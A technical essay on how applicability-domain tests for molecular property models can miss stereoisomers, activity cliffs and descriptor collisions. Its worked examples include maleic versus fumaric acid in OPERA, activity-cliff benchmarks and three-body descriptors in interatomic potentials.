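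The global domain test is leverage, with a limit of 3p/n, where p is the number of chosen descriptors and n is the number of training molecules. For melting point, with 16 descriptors and 6,486 training molecules, the limit is 0.0074. The local test is an index from 0 to 1 based on the distances to the five nearest training molecules. A molecule that passes the global test and has a local index above 0.6 counts as reliable. If its local index is between 0.4 and 0.6, it probably sits in a gap between training molecules, and the user should be cautious. A molecule that fails the global test can still be trusted if its local index is above 0.6, but not if it is below 0.4. A separate confidence index reflects how accurately the model predicts the five neighbours.

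The tests detect novelty that the descriptors record. In the model for logP, which measures how a substance divides between octanol and water, the plastics stabiliser Irganox 1010 has a local index of only 0.11 and a confidence index of 0.2, so a user would know to distrust the prediction.

But both tests use only the chosen descriptors, and that choice can discard evidence that a molecule is unusual, even when stereochemistry isn't involved. If no training molecule contains boron, the number of boron atoms is zero throughout the training set, and the filter for nearly constant descriptors removes it. The tests then can't use the boron count to distinguish a new molecule with three boron atoms from the training molecules. The boron count corresponds to the second coordinate in the first section's toy example, which was also zero for every training point. Another descriptor may still reflect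 the boron indirectly, but the model for octanol-air partitioning has only two descriptors.

### Maleic and fumaric acid

Maleic acid and fumaric acid each have two carbon atoms joined by a double bond, with an acid group on each carbon. The double bond does not rotate freely, so the acid groups stay on the same side in maleic acid and on opposite sides in fumaric acid. In maleic acid they can form a hydrogen bond with each other. In fumaric acid they bond to neighbouring molecules instead, which makes the crystal harder to break up. Maleic acid melts at about 135 °C and fumaric acid at about 287 °C. At room temperature, maleic acid is roughly a hundred times as soluble in water as fumaric acid.

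The workflow papers list no exception for double bonds when they describe removing stereochemistry, and graph-based descriptors would not capture the difference anyway. (According to *"MS-Ready" structures for non-targeted high-resolution mass spectrometry screening studies* (McEachran, Mansouri and colleagues, 2018), the workflow strips fumarate from salts, but fumaric acid on its own should pass through.) The two acids therefore have the same values for all 16 descriptors in the melting-point model, and so the same leverage, five neighbours and prediction.

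That prediction must be wrong by at least 76 °C, half the difference, for one of the acids, compared with the model's typical error of 52 °C on test molecules. For solubility, a hundredfold difference is two units on a logarithmic scale, so the prediction must be off by at least one unit for one of them, compared with a typical error of 0.86.

If both acids are in the training data, the workflow treats them as duplicates. Mansouri and colleagues averaged duplicates if their measurements were fairly close relative to the standard deviation of the whole dataset, and otherwise deleted both. The paper gives no exact cut-off, but its reported accuracy implies a standard deviation of about 52/√(1 − 0.74) ≈ 102 °C for melting points, so the two acids differ by about one and a half standard deviations. If that counts as close, the training set contains one molecule with a melting point of 211 °C,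 which neither acid has. A user who submits either acid then gets a training example at distance zero, which raises the local index.

If the acids count as too different, the modellers delete both from the data. Deleting discordant duplicates is a reasonable way to remove measurement errors, but it also removes the stereoisomers that differ most. The modellers split the data into training and test sets only after this step, so the test set cannot contain a pair that would expose the problem in either case. The confidence index cannot reveal the problem either, because it depends on the same cleaned data.

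Restoring the pairs to the test set would barely change the overall accuracy. If 20 such pairs, with an error of 76 °C on each molecule, were added to the 2,167 molecules in the melting-point test set, the root-mean-square error would rise from 52.3 to 52.8 °C. Similarly, Mansouri and colleagues note that an older logP model did very badly on a group of 280 chemicals without much effect on its overall statistics.

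OPERA's treatment of salts shows that its developers can restore discarded information when a property depends on it. Guanidine melts at 50 °C and its hydrochloride salt at 182 °C, but the two have the same structure after the workflow strips the chloride. For melting and boiling points, the modellers therefore took the salt into account when they looked for duplicates. OPERA now uses an identifier for the salt as an extra descriptor in four models, including those for melting point and water solubility. A similar label for cis and trans double bonds would separate maleic from fumaric acid if the training data contained enough labelled pairs.

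### Mirror images and biological activity

Enantiomers are stereoisomers that are mirror images of each other. Two pure enantiomers have the same melting point and solubility in water, so a model of these properties loses nothing by giving them the same descriptors. An equal mixture of the two may melt at a different temperature. Maleic and fumaric acid are stereoisomers but not mirror images, so their properties can differ.

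Proteins are "handed", so enantiomers can have very different effects in the body. Dextromethorphan is a common ingredient of cough medicines, while its mirror image, levomethorphan, is a strong opioid painkiller. If the training data for a model of opioid activity included levomethorphan but not dextromethorphan, dextromethorphan would be at distance zero from the training data and the model would predict strong activity. If the data included only dextromethorphan, the model would predict little opioid activity for levomethorphan, and the domain test would accept that prediction too.

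Newer versions of OPERA predict estrogen receptor activity using a consensus of models from CERAPP, an international project. 17α-estradiol differs from estradiol, the main human estrogen, only in the direction of one hydroxyl group, but it is a much weaker estrogen. A model that receives identical descriptors for the two molecules can be right about both if it only classifies them as active or inactive, but if it predicts potency, it has to be wrong about at least one of them.

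CERAPP combined about 50 models from 17 research groups, which used a variety of methods but all received structures from the same QSAR-ready workflow. The models' agreement on the two forms of estradiol would therefore be no evidence that the forms behave alike, even though the OECD framework treats consistent predictions as more reliable when models are independent in their training sets, techniques or descriptors. A similar problem arises in comparing two image encoders that both receive a photograph at the same reduced resolution.

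### Why modellers remove stereochemistry

The first reason for using two-dimensional descriptors is simplicity. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that three-dimensional descriptors might add useful information, but they avoided them because flexible molecules can take many shapes, and the descriptor values depend on which shape the software generates. Two-dimensional descriptors are also faster to compute and easier to explain to a regulator.

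A more serious obstacle is missing data. Martinez-Mayorga, Rosas-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *The pursuit of accurate predictive models of the bioactivity of small molecules*, traced molecules with unspecified stereochemistry in two public databases back to their original publications. In early screening programmes, researchers test hundreds of thousands of compounds to find new types of active molecule and don't yet need to know which enantiomer is responsible. Other laboratories synthesise and test a mixture of both enantiomers. In one project on inhibitors of the enzyme Bruton's tyrosine kinase, researchers discussed stereochemistry only late in the optimisation. Measurements for separate isomers, where they exist, may come from different assays and so not be comparable.

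If most training molecules lack a stereochemistry label, a descriptor for stereochemistry mostly reflects which laboratories reported it. Removing the labels ensures that all the molecules are described with the same kinds of information.

Some modellers also argue that the loss is small. Revvity Signals, which provides the Percepta prediction software, says its models usually treat stereoisomers alike. It finds that stereochemistry usually has little systematic effect on properties such as logP and acidity beyond experimental error. For toxicity, it accepts that biology is often stereoselective but considers the data too limited for robust models. The claim about logP and acidity is reasonable as an average, but there are large exceptions. Maleic acid has a first pKa of about 1.9, compared with about 3.0 for its stereoisomer fumaric acid, which makes maleic acid more than ten times as strong.

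These are good reasons to build a model without stereochemistry, but they don't justify reporting that a molecule is inside the domain without mentioning that the test ignored part of its structure. The OECD framework requires the input to be representative of the substance, which could cover this case, but its examples of structures that need special preparation are salts, ionisable molecules and tautomers (forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom).

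### Descriptors that record the arrangement

Descriptors that can distinguish stereoisomers have existed for years. Martinez-Mayorga and colleagues list chirality (handedness) corrections for graph-based descriptors, along with methods that compare molecules in three dimensions. ECFP has an option to include chirality. Some newer fingerprints attach the standard labels R and S to fragments centred on a chiral atom, use a question mark where the arrangement is unknown, and record whether a double bond is cis or trans.

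Another approach uses geometry. Draw vectors a, b and c from a chiral atom to three of its neighbours, taken in a fixed order of priority, and compute the triple product

a · (b × c)

The scalar triple product a · (b × c) is 1 for a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). In the mirror image, c becomes (0, 0, −1) and the product becomes −1, although every length and angle is unchanged. Aires-de-Sousa, Baimacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Chirality Encoding for Machine Learning*, are developing atom-centred descriptors based on triple products.

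A descriptor for chirality alone would still not distinguish maleic from fumaric acid. Each is identical to its own mirror image, so neither is chiral, and a flat arrangement of atoms has a triple product of zero. Distances between atoms do separate the two acids, because the acid groups are closer together in maleic acid, but these distances are the same for mirror images. Three-dimensional descriptors can also give identical values for other pairs of different structures. An engineer who switches on an option called "chirality" should therefore test it on both a pair of mirror images and a cis-trans pair such as these acids.

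New methods still omit stereochemical information by default. Bernal‐Jaquez, Ridout‐Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *MSI*, combine the Mahalanobis distance with Mol2Vec, which learns a vector of 300 numbers for each molecular fragment and adds up a molecule's fragment vectors. They propose using the resulting map of chemical space to define applicability domains. They state that their version creates the fragments without chirality, so stereoisomers have identical vectors and the Mahalanobis distance, which can enlarge small differences, cannot distinguish them.

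Descriptors that distinguish stereoisomers help the predictive model only if the measurements cover different isomers. Otherwise, the selection step may delete them along with the other uninformative descriptors. The domain test depends less on measurements because it compares structures, so it can use descriptors that the predictive model lacks. A modeller could keep OPERA's 16 descriptors for predicting melting points and run the neighbour search on a fingerprint that includes stereochemistry. The search would then find fumaric acid as the nearest training molecule to maleic acid, at a distance above zero.

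### Checking the structure before the recipe

A more direct remedy is to check the submitted structure for information that the descriptors will drop. This input-space check is easy in chemistry because the input is a short, exact text. The InChI code has separate sections for stereochemistry. The codes for maleic and fumaric acid differ only in the last character, which is a minus sign for maleic acid and a plus sign for fumaric acid.

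The check could work as follows:

1. Before standardisation, look for stereochemistry in the submitted structure.
2. If it is there and the model's descriptors ignore it, attach a warning to the prediction.
3. Search the original training records for molecules that match once stereochemistry is removed, and show the user which isomers they are and their measured values.

A user who submitted maleic acid would learn that the model cannot distinguish it from fumaric acid, and that fumaric acid melts at 287 °C. The QSAR-ready workflow already records much of the information needed to report this. According to Mansouri and colleagues, its summary file lists each original structure next to the standardised one.

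Many drugs and natural products have stereochemistry, so the warning would appear often and users may learn to ignore it. Showing it only when the stereochemical difference could affect the predicted property would help. A melting-point model could omit the warning for a pure enantiomer when the matching training record is its mirror image, but a receptor-binding model should keep it. The check also has to handle structures with missing stereochemical labels. A molecule with three unlabelled chiral atoms may represent up to 2³ = 8 substances, but the first step would find no stereochemistry in it. Software can detect such atoms from the graph and report that the input is ambiguous.

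The original records also allow a representation audit that needs no unfamiliar molecules. Put all the molecules with identical descriptors into a group. The best single prediction for a group is the average of its measured values, so no model using those descriptors can have a mean squared error on the N molecules below

(1/N) Σ over groups Σ over molecules i in the group (yᵢ − group average)²

For a group containing only the two acids, each term is 76² = 5,776. Some of the spread in real groups comes from measurement error, which can be estimated from repeated measurements of the same isomer. The OPERA developers had the necessary values before they averaged or deleted the duplicates. If they had published the spread for each property, users would know which properties the loss of stereochemistry matters for.

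### Unseen fragments, mechanisms and metabolism

Another input-space check looks for fragments that are absent from the training set. It would catch the molecule with boron because it uses the structure rather than the selected descriptors. Under the OECD framework, such gaps are especially important when a model predicts that a substance has no biological effect. A model that looks for known toxic fragments may find none only because the harmful fragment was missing from its training data. Some software has to perform this check. Bernal‐Jaquez and colleagues had to discard any molecule with a fragment missing from Mol2Vec's vocabulary because the fragment had no vector.

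Fumaric acid passes a fragment check if maleic acid is in the training set, unless the fragments carry cis and trans labels. A list of fragments also omits how often each one occurs. Decane and icosane, straight chains of 10 and 20 carbon atoms, have the same fragments in a standard binary ECFP fingerprint, so their Tanimoto similarity is 1, although decane boils at about 174 °C and icosane at about 343 °C. Counting the fragments distinguishes decane from icosane, but it doesn't distinguish fumaric acid from maleic acid.

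Sahigara and colleagues describe a stricter procedure in which a molecule must pass four stages. The first compares its physicochemical properties with the ranges in the training set. The second checks its structural similarity to chemicals that the model predicts correctly. The third checks whether the molecule could act by the mechanism on which the model is based, for example through a particular reactive group. The fourth applies when the body converts the substance into something else before it acts, and assesses how reliably the software simulates that metabolism.

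The later stages add knowledge from outside the training data that distances between descriptors cannot provide, and this knowledge could in principle distinguish the two acids. Fumaric acid is a normal product of human metabolism, and the enzyme fumarase converts it to malic acid but does not act on maleic acid. A metabolic simulator that included the geometry in this rule would predict different products for the two acids, but one that used only the molecular graph would predict the same pathway for both. The mechanistic stage has a similar limit, since both acids contain the same reactive group, a double bond next to an acid group. These stages can therefore detect a difference in stereochemistry only if they receive the original structure, before a workflow such as QSAR-ready removes the stereochemical information.

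## Molecules near the training data that are still badly predicted

Maleic and fumaric acid are at distance zero from each other in OPERA's descriptors, so a domain test has to treat them alike. Most new molecules are at some distance above zero from the training data, and that distance predicts the model's error moderately well on average. But two molecules can be close together and still differ greatly in activity, so a model trained on one may be badly wrong about the other.

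### Error usually rises with distance

In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a graph neural network to classify molecules on 11 toxicity tests. They grouped similar molecules into clusters and put each cluster entirely in either the training set or the test set. They then sorted the test molecules into quarters by Tanimoto similarity to the closest training molecule. The mean AUROC, which measures how well the model separates toxic from non-toxic molecules, rose from 0.77 in the most distant quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.13 to 0.08.

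The trend varied between tests. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for binding to part of the estrogen receptor, but hardly changed for one test of mutations in bacteria. Strømme and colleagues warn against using similarity as a rule for judging single molecules. The model did far better than chance even on the most distant quarter of molecules, so rejecting all of them would discard many correct predictions.

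The study also leaves out the shortest distances. Before splitting the data, Strømme and colleagues removed molecules until no two had a fingerprint similarity above 0.95. This keeps near-duplicates from inflating the results, but it also removes every pair with identical fingerprints, which a distance check would accept most readily.

Distance might be unnecessary if models gave wider error bars for unfamiliar molecules. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) therefore tested whether distance also shows when the error bars are wrong. It used random forests on fingerprints, with two methods that calibrate uncertainty on held-out data. For numerical properties, conformal prediction gives an interval that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time, here 68%. For yes-or-no properties, Venn-ABERS gives a probability that should match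 the observed frequency. Neither method is reliable if new molecules differ too much from the calibration data.

The study's domain test uses the nearest-neighbour limit from the previous section, d + Z × s, with three neighbours and a Z of about 1.64. The test molecules were either measured later than the training data or, for the public potency data, came from clusters left out of training. In the table, ChEMBL is a public database of measured activities, Tox21 is a toxicity screening programme and Syngenta is an agrochemical company. The last two columns give the share of targets or time points with worse results outside the domain, shown as a range because the study used several measures of quality.

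| Test data | Molecules outside the domain | Predictions worse outside | Uncertainty estimates worse outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL, active or inactive, 12 targets | 57–96% | 67–83% | 25–92% |
| Tox21, 12 tests | 2–4% | 25–100% | 67–100% |
| ChEMBL, potency, 21 targets | 0–90% | 85–100% | 60–95% |
| Syngenta, persistence in soil, 4 time points | 15–39% | 0–75% | 75–100% |
| Syngenta, logP, 4 time points | 15–39% | 100% | 50–100% |

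(The 15–39% is a single range for both Syngenta datasets.)

The differences mostly went in the expected direction, but few were statistically significant. After correction for multiple testing, the drop in prediction quality was significant for 17% to 50% of the ChEMBL targets in the first row, for at most 5% of the potency targets and for none of the Tox21 tests. The Tox21 test sets had only 4 to 20 molecules outside the domain, too few to show much. The logP data gave the clearest result. Inside the domain, the intervals contained at least 68% of the measured values at two of the four time points and just under 68% at a third. Outside the domain, they contained less than 68% at all four time points.

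The share of molecules outside the domain is a practical problem, because a chemist whose test rejects 96% of new molecules learns little about which predictions to use. With the same settings, the test rejected at least 57% of the molecules in one collection and at most 4% in another. Hosni and colleagues link this difference to the diversity of the training set. When training molecules are far apart, as in Tox21, the limit is loose and few new molecules exceed it.

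How well a molecule's distance from the training data predicts a model's error depends on how that distance is measured. Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory*, trained graph neural networks on properties of small organic molecules and metal complexes, such as polarizability. They ranked the test molecules by distance to the nearest training molecule and measured how the error grew as they included more distant ones. Distance in the network's own features was the most useful guide to error. Fingerprint distances helped only modestly. The best fingerprint in five of the seven tasks was the study's own, which uses the positions of the atoms in space.

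This result makes sense because a network's features reflect what it uses to make its predictions. But it is an average over many molecules, so it does not rule out collisions. The tasks also involved computed physical properties, which probably change more smoothly with structure than how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

### Activity cliffs

An activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different activity. *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which adding one hydroxyl group makes a molecule almost a thousand times as potent against factor Xa, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. A common definition of a cliff requires at least a tenfold difference in potency and a similarity above some limit, such as 90%.

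The structure-activity landscape index (SALI) measures how steep the change is. For molecules i and j with activities y and distance d,

SALI = |y_i − y_j| / d(i, j)

If two molecules have activities of 6 and 8 and lie 0.1 apart, their SALI is 2/0.1 = 20. In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) define a cliff as an activity difference above one limit at a distance below another, and describe this as equivalent to a SALI above the ratio of the two limits. Every such cliff does have a SALI above that ratio, but so do some pairs that aren't cliffs. With limits of 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 10. A pair that differs by 0.5 units at a distance of 0.01 has a SALI of 50, although the difference is below the limit and one molecule is only about three times as potent as the other.

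SALI is a slope, so it limits what a smooth model can do. Suppose a model's output changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Then its prediction for at least one of the two molecules is wrong by at least

(|y_i − y_j| − K d) / 2

For the pair with activities of 6 and 8, a model with K = 5 must be wrong by at least (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75 units on one of them. If K is 20 or more, the formula for this minimum error gives zero or less, so the model could get both right, although a cliff at such a small distance is still hard to predict. If d is zero, the minimum error is 1 unit for any K, so no model can predict the cliff from that representation.

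Distance-preserving networks may make activity cliffs between molecules a small distance apart harder to predict. Their upper Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the features can change with the input, so the predictions can't change quickly either unless the output layer is steep.

### How badly models predict cliffs

The standard benchmark comes from van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022). *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* tested 24 methods on 30 protein targets, with more than 35,000 different molecules in all. Two molecules formed a cliff if their potencies differed at least tenfold and they were more than 90% similar in their fingerprints, their central scaffolds, or their SMILES strings, which describe molecules as text. Under this broad definition, 7% to 52% of molecules belonged to at least one cliff, depending on the target.

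Van Tilborg and colleagues split the data so that close relatives of the test molecules stayed in the training set. A distance-based detector would therefore tend to accept the cliff molecules. Models that used fixed descriptors had typical errors of 0.41 to 1.35 log units over all test molecules and 0.62 to 1.60 over those in cliffs. Neural networks that learned directly from molecular graphs or text did worse on cliffs than the best models with fixed descriptors.

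The gap is smaller than the word "cliff" suggests, partly because of the tenfold definition. If a model predicts the midpoint for two molecules that differ by exactly one log unit, it is wrong by 0.5 on each, which is within the ordinary error for many targets. Cliffs of this size raise the average error but don't always produce unusually large errors.

Dablander and colleagues used a stricter definition of a cliff: a potency difference of at least a hundredfold between matched molecular pairs, which share a core and differ in one small part. They tested all nine combinations of three representations and three kinds of model on factor Xa, the dopamine D2 receptor and the main protease of SARS-CoV-2. They counted a cliff as predicted if the activities the model predicted for the two molecules differed by more than 1.5 units. When neither molecule was in the training set, the models missed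 most of the cliffs.

The models found many more cliffs when one molecule of the pair was in the training set and its measured activity replaced the prediction. This is the usual situation for a molecule that passes a domain test, because it has a close neighbour with a known activity. An engineer can therefore compare the model's prediction for the new molecule with the neighbour's measured value. A large difference may indicate a cliff, and when the models predicted a cliff this way, they usually identified the more potent molecule correctly over 90% of the time. The comparison misses a cliff if the model wrongly predicts a value close to the neighbour's.

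More recent work has tried to separate the features of cliff pairs. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, trained graph neural networks on the 30 targets from the 2022 benchmark. Their training loss added a contrastive term to the ordinary prediction error. This term moves each molecule's features closer to those of molecules with similar activity and further from those of molecules with very different activity, even if their structures are similar.

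The lowest average error on cliff molecules was 0.762 units. The same architecture trained without the contrastive term had an average error of 0.677 on all test molecules, so cliffs remain harder than average. In the one dataset for which the study plots the features, distance was unrelated to differences in activity after ordinary training, but clearly related to them with several contrastive losses. But Surendran and Miranda-Quintana found no clear improvement in predicted activities, and the best loss varied by target. Moving cliff pairs apart in the features is therefore not enough to predict their activities well.

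### Zero distance and small distance

Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues compared 15 ways of measuring distance on the same three targets that Dablander and colleagues used. Six combined a fingerprint with either the Tanimoto or the Dice similarity formula. The other nine combined one of three pretrained neural networks (MolFormer, ChemBERTa and Chemeleon) with one of three distance formulas. The table shows three of the 15. Morgan fingerprints are the same general type as ECFP.

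| Representation and similarity | Stereoisomer cliff pairs at distance zero | Cliff pairs above 90% similarity, viral protease |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan fingerprint, Tanimoto | 100% | 142 |
| Chemeleon network, cosine | 0% | 752 |
| RDKit fingerprint, Dice | 100% | 7,903 |

The number of cliffs varies by a factor of about 55, although the molecules and measurements are the same. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the representations. Part of the variation comes from the different scales of the Dice and Tanimoto similarities. For any fingerprint, the Dice similarity is 2T/(1 + T), where T is the Tanimoto similarity, so a Dice similarity of 0.90 corresponds to a Tanimoto similarity of only 0.82, and more pairs meet the same 90% limit under Dice. We can't tell from the cliff counts which representation has kept more information.

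Ranking the pairs by distance avoids the arbitrary limit. If distance had no relation to activity, the closest 1% of pairs would contain 1% of all the pairs with large activity differences. With Morgan fingerprints and Tanimoto similarity, the curves fitted in the study imply about 0.46% for the viral protease but 0.88% for the dopamine receptor. So for the dopamine receptor, a pair in the closest 1% is almost as likely as an average pair to have a large difference. However, that 1% includes about 63 pairs per molecule on average, many of which are not especially close. The measurements also came from many laboratories, which may have added noise.

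The count at distance zero does not depend on the scale, since identical fingerprints have a similarity of 1 under both formulas. All six fingerprint combinations put every stereoisomer cliff pair at distance zero, for all three targets. None of the 15 combinations put any matched-pair cliff there. In these data, the fingerprints have lost the difference between the stereoisomers. They do encode the differences in the matched pairs, but the activity changes steeply. More data or a more flexible model might therefore help with the matched pairs, but the stereoisomers need a different representation.

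The stereoisomer result depends partly on the settings, so Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues go too far in calling it a hard architectural failure. Dablander and colleagues switched on the chirality option in their ECFP fingerprints, which should separate many of these pairs. Van Tilborg and colleagues excluded cliffs caused by chirality, so a method that fixed this problem would not score better on their benchmark for doing so.

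A distance above zero doesn't guarantee that the difference is usable. ChemBERTa gave every stereoisomer cliff a nonzero distance, but it placed almost all pairs of molecules about equally far apart, with a standard deviation of only 4% to 5% of the mean distance. Classifiers trained to recognise cliffs from its features did about as well as chance. MolFormer's distances between stereoisomers varied much more, and the study recommends it for work that depends on stereochemistry. However, MolFormer's inputs are SMILES strings, in which stereoisomers can differ by a character or two, so some distance between them is expected even if the network has learned nothing about their shapes. The study does not test whether these distances help predict which isomer is more potent.

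Even fingerprints that include geometry can be identical for different molecules. The fingerprint that Toney and colleagues propose separates maleic and fumaric acid, giving them a similarity of 0.869. But it describes geometry only by the distances between atoms, so two enantiomers in mirror-image shapes still get identical fingerprints.

### Counting zero-distance pairs as an audit

These results suggest a simple representation audit that needs only the training data:

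1. Compute the representation of every molecule with a measured activity, before merging any duplicates.
2. List the pairs at distance zero whose original structures differ.
3. Count those whose activities differ by more than repeated measurements of one molecule usually do.
4. Examine what the counted pairs have in common.

Suppose the list has 40 pairs, and in 15 of them the potencies differ more than tenfold. No model that uses the representation can predict both molecules in any of those 15 pairs to within half a unit. If 13 of the 15 are pairs of stereoisomers, the representation needs to include stereochemistry. If most differ in the length of a carbon chain, it needs to count fragments instead of only recording whether they occur. Some collisions may also come from mapping many fragments to a fixed number of positions, such as 1,024, and a longer fingerprint would separate those. Counting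 the pairs by how they differ shows which discarded properties cause the accuracy loss measured by the group calculation in the previous section.

The audit has to come before the usual data cleaning, because cleaning can delete the pairs the audit is meant to find, as OPERA's treatment of duplicates showed. Dablander and colleagues, for example, removed 174 sets of duplicate molecules from the dopamine data because their measurements differed by more than a factor of ten.

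A count of zero collisions is reassuring only if the data contain pairs that could have collided. If a collection has only one measured isomer of each molecule, the count for stereochemistry will be zero even if the representation discards stereochemistry. The count also applies to only one activity at a time, since two isomers may bind equally well to one protein and very differently to another. Learned features are rarely exactly equal, because tiny numerical differences separate almost all molecules, so an auditor using them should also look at the closest pairs, ranked by SALI.

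The ranking can also improve the domain test. If the training molecules nearest to a new one have very different activities, the software can warn that activity changes sharply in that region, even though the distance is small. OPERA's confidence index, which reflects the model's errors on five neighbours, works similarly. Neither method can detect an activity cliff when the training data contain molecules from only one side of it.

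### The Williams plot and domains that look too good

Evidence that a domain test works can be misleading. Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, built a model of how a compound divides between the brain and the blood. They assessed its domain with a Williams plot, a common chart of each compound's standardised residual (the measured value minus the prediction, divided by a standard deviation) against its leverage. The model had 40 descriptors and 740 training compounds, so the leverage limit was 3 × 41/740 = 0.166. A compound counted as outside the domain if its leverage exceeded this limit or its standardised residual was above 3 or below −3.

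Of the 212 test compounds, 13 fell outside the boundary. Their typical error was 0.960 log units, compared with 0.435 for the rest. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the boundary effectively marks the limits of the model's reliability. But only nine of the 13 exceeded the leverage limit. The other four had ordinary descriptors and were outside only because the model had predicted them badly. Computing a residual requires the measured value, which nobody has for a new drug candidate, so in use the test would have accepted all four.

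It is possible to estimate how much these four compounds affect the comparison. If the study scaled the residuals by their standard deviation on the test set, 0.473, each of the four was wrong by more than 3 × 0.473 = 1.42 units, a factor of about 26. Together they contributed at least 4 × 1.42² ≈ 8.1 to the squared error of the outside group, which totals 13 × 0.960² ≈ 12.0. The nine compounds with high leverage then had a typical error of at most

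√((12.0 − 8.1)/9) ≈ 0.66

Moving the four back inside raises the error there from 0.435 to at least 0.47. So the part of the test that would work on new compounds separates errors of at least 0.47 from errors of at most 0.66, a much smaller difference than the one reported. (These figures are approximate, because the errors reported for the two groups do not combine exactly to the overall error of 0.474.)

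The study's error bars are also too narrow. Its 90% interval for compounds inside the domain is ±0.64 units, or 1.35 times the overall error. Under the study's assumption of a normal distribution, that interval covers only about 82% of cases. A 90% interval would be about ±0.78 units.

A Williams plot is still useful during model development, because a large residual at low leverage identifies a compound with ordinary descriptors but an unexpected measured value. The measurement may be wrong, or the compound may be part of an activity cliff. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that some of their largest errors involve strong binding to proteins or active transport, in which proteins carry a compound across the barrier. Their model and descriptors don't capture either process well. Knowing this can help the modeller choose better descriptors, but the domain shouldn't be described as if the test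 had detected these compounds in advance.

Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models*, found a related problem in five published models of androgen receptor activity and membrane permeability. They used decision trees to divide the molecules into groups with different error rates. The great majority of the predictions that the domain tests had wrongly marked as reliable were in the groups with the highest error rates. A model can therefore have a low average error within its domain and still fail often in parts of it.

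They recommend that developers analyse errors in this way before relying on a domain test. A decision tree based on descriptors can assign a new molecule to a group without its true activity, which is needed to calculate a residual. Developers could therefore use the tree to warn users about a region where the model has often been wrong, even if many training molecules lie nearby.

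## Atomic environments that standard descriptors cannot tell apart

Two-dimensional molecular descriptors give stereoisomers the same values because they leave out geometry, but descriptors computed from the exact positions of the atoms can also give different arrangements the same values. These collisions matter for machine-learned interatomic potentials, which use the positions and elements of a set of atoms to predict their energy and the force on each atom. Researchers train these potentials on accurate but slow quantum-mechanical calculations, then use them to simulate how the atoms move. A long simulation can reach arrangements unlike any in the training data, so some programs run a novelty check at every step.

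Most potentials compute the energy as a sum of one contribution per atom. Each contribution depends on the atom's environment, which consists of the neighbours within a cutoff distance such as 6 ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). Raw coordinates are a poor input because moving, rotating or reflecting the whole structure, or renumbering two atoms of the same element, changes them but not the energy. Descriptors are therefore designed to discard position, orientation, handedness and atom order. *Benchmarking short-range machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations of metal/electrolyte interfaces* (2026) explains that the model then doesn't have to learn these symmetries from the training data. *Physics-inspired structural representations for molecules and materials* (Musil, Grisafi and colleagues, 2021) adds that descriptors should be complete, meaning that structures that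 differ in any other way should have different descriptors.

The usual descriptors are equivalent to unordered lists of small groups of atoms:

- Two-body descriptors list the distance from the central atom to each neighbour.
- Three-body descriptors list a triangle for each pair of neighbours, given by two distances and the angle between them.
- Four-body descriptors list a tetrahedron for each set of three neighbours.

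Many potentials stopped at body order three because higher orders take more computation. SOAP, one of the best-known descriptors, is three-body in its common "power spectrum" form. *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (Pozdnyakov, Willatt et al., 2020) showed that the triangles in an environment are not enough to identify it, though researchers had widely believed they were.

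### Four atoms on a circle

Environments P and Q each have four identical atoms on a circle around a central atom. These neighbours sit at 0, 45, 135 and 180 degrees in P, and at 0, 45, 90 and 225 degrees in Q. They form six pairs in each environment.

| Pair in P | Pair in Q | Angle between them in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 45° | 0° and 45° | 45° |
| 135° and 180° | 45° and 90° | 45° |
| 45° and 135° | 0° and 90° | 90° |
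| 0° and 135° | 0° and 225° | 135° |
| 45° and 180° | 90° and 225° | 135° |
| 0° and 180° | 45° and 225° | 180° |

All the neighbours are equally far from the centre, so P and Q have the same triangles. But the gaps between successive atoms around the circle are 45, 90, 45 and 180 degrees in P, and 45, 45, 135 and 135 degrees in Q. Rotations and reflections preserve these gaps, so neither can turn P into Q.

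The list of triangles doesn't record which triangles share an atom. In P, the two 45-degree angles involve four different atoms, while in Q they share the atom at 45 degrees. If every neighbour were at a different distance from the centre, one could use the distances to work out which neighbours form each angle. Different elements can also distinguish neighbours.

The atoms need not lie in a plane. Four neighbours have 4 × 3 − 3 = 9 degrees of freedom once rotations are removed, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues found a family of colliding pairs with seven degrees of freedom. An environment must therefore satisfy two exact conditions to belong to the family. A random environment has zero probability of satisfying both, but it can easily lie close to one that does. With three or fewer neighbours, three-body descriptors have no collisions.

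### Errors on methane

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested the effect on distorted methane molecules, in which four hydrogen atoms surround a carbon atom. They trained a Gaussian process to predict the energy of shapes on and around a line of exact collisions. With three-body descriptors centred on the carbon, the typical error was 12 kcal/mol, whereas chemists usually regard an error of 1 kcal/mol as accurate. Four-body descriptors reduced the error to 0.011 kcal/mol. These descriptors also separate P from Q, because Q contains three neighbours with mutual angles of 45, 45 and 90 degrees and P does not.

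Adding three-body descriptors centred on the hydrogens reduced the error to 0.027 kcal/mol, almost as low. The circle shows why descriptors centred on other atoms can help. In P, every outer atom has exactly one other outer atom 45 degrees away. In Q, the atom at 45 degrees has two and the atom at 225 degrees has none, so even a list of distances from each outer atom distinguishes P from Q. A model of the total energy can use this difference, but a model that predicts a property of the central atom, such as its nuclear magnetic resonance signal, from that atom's descriptors alone cannot.

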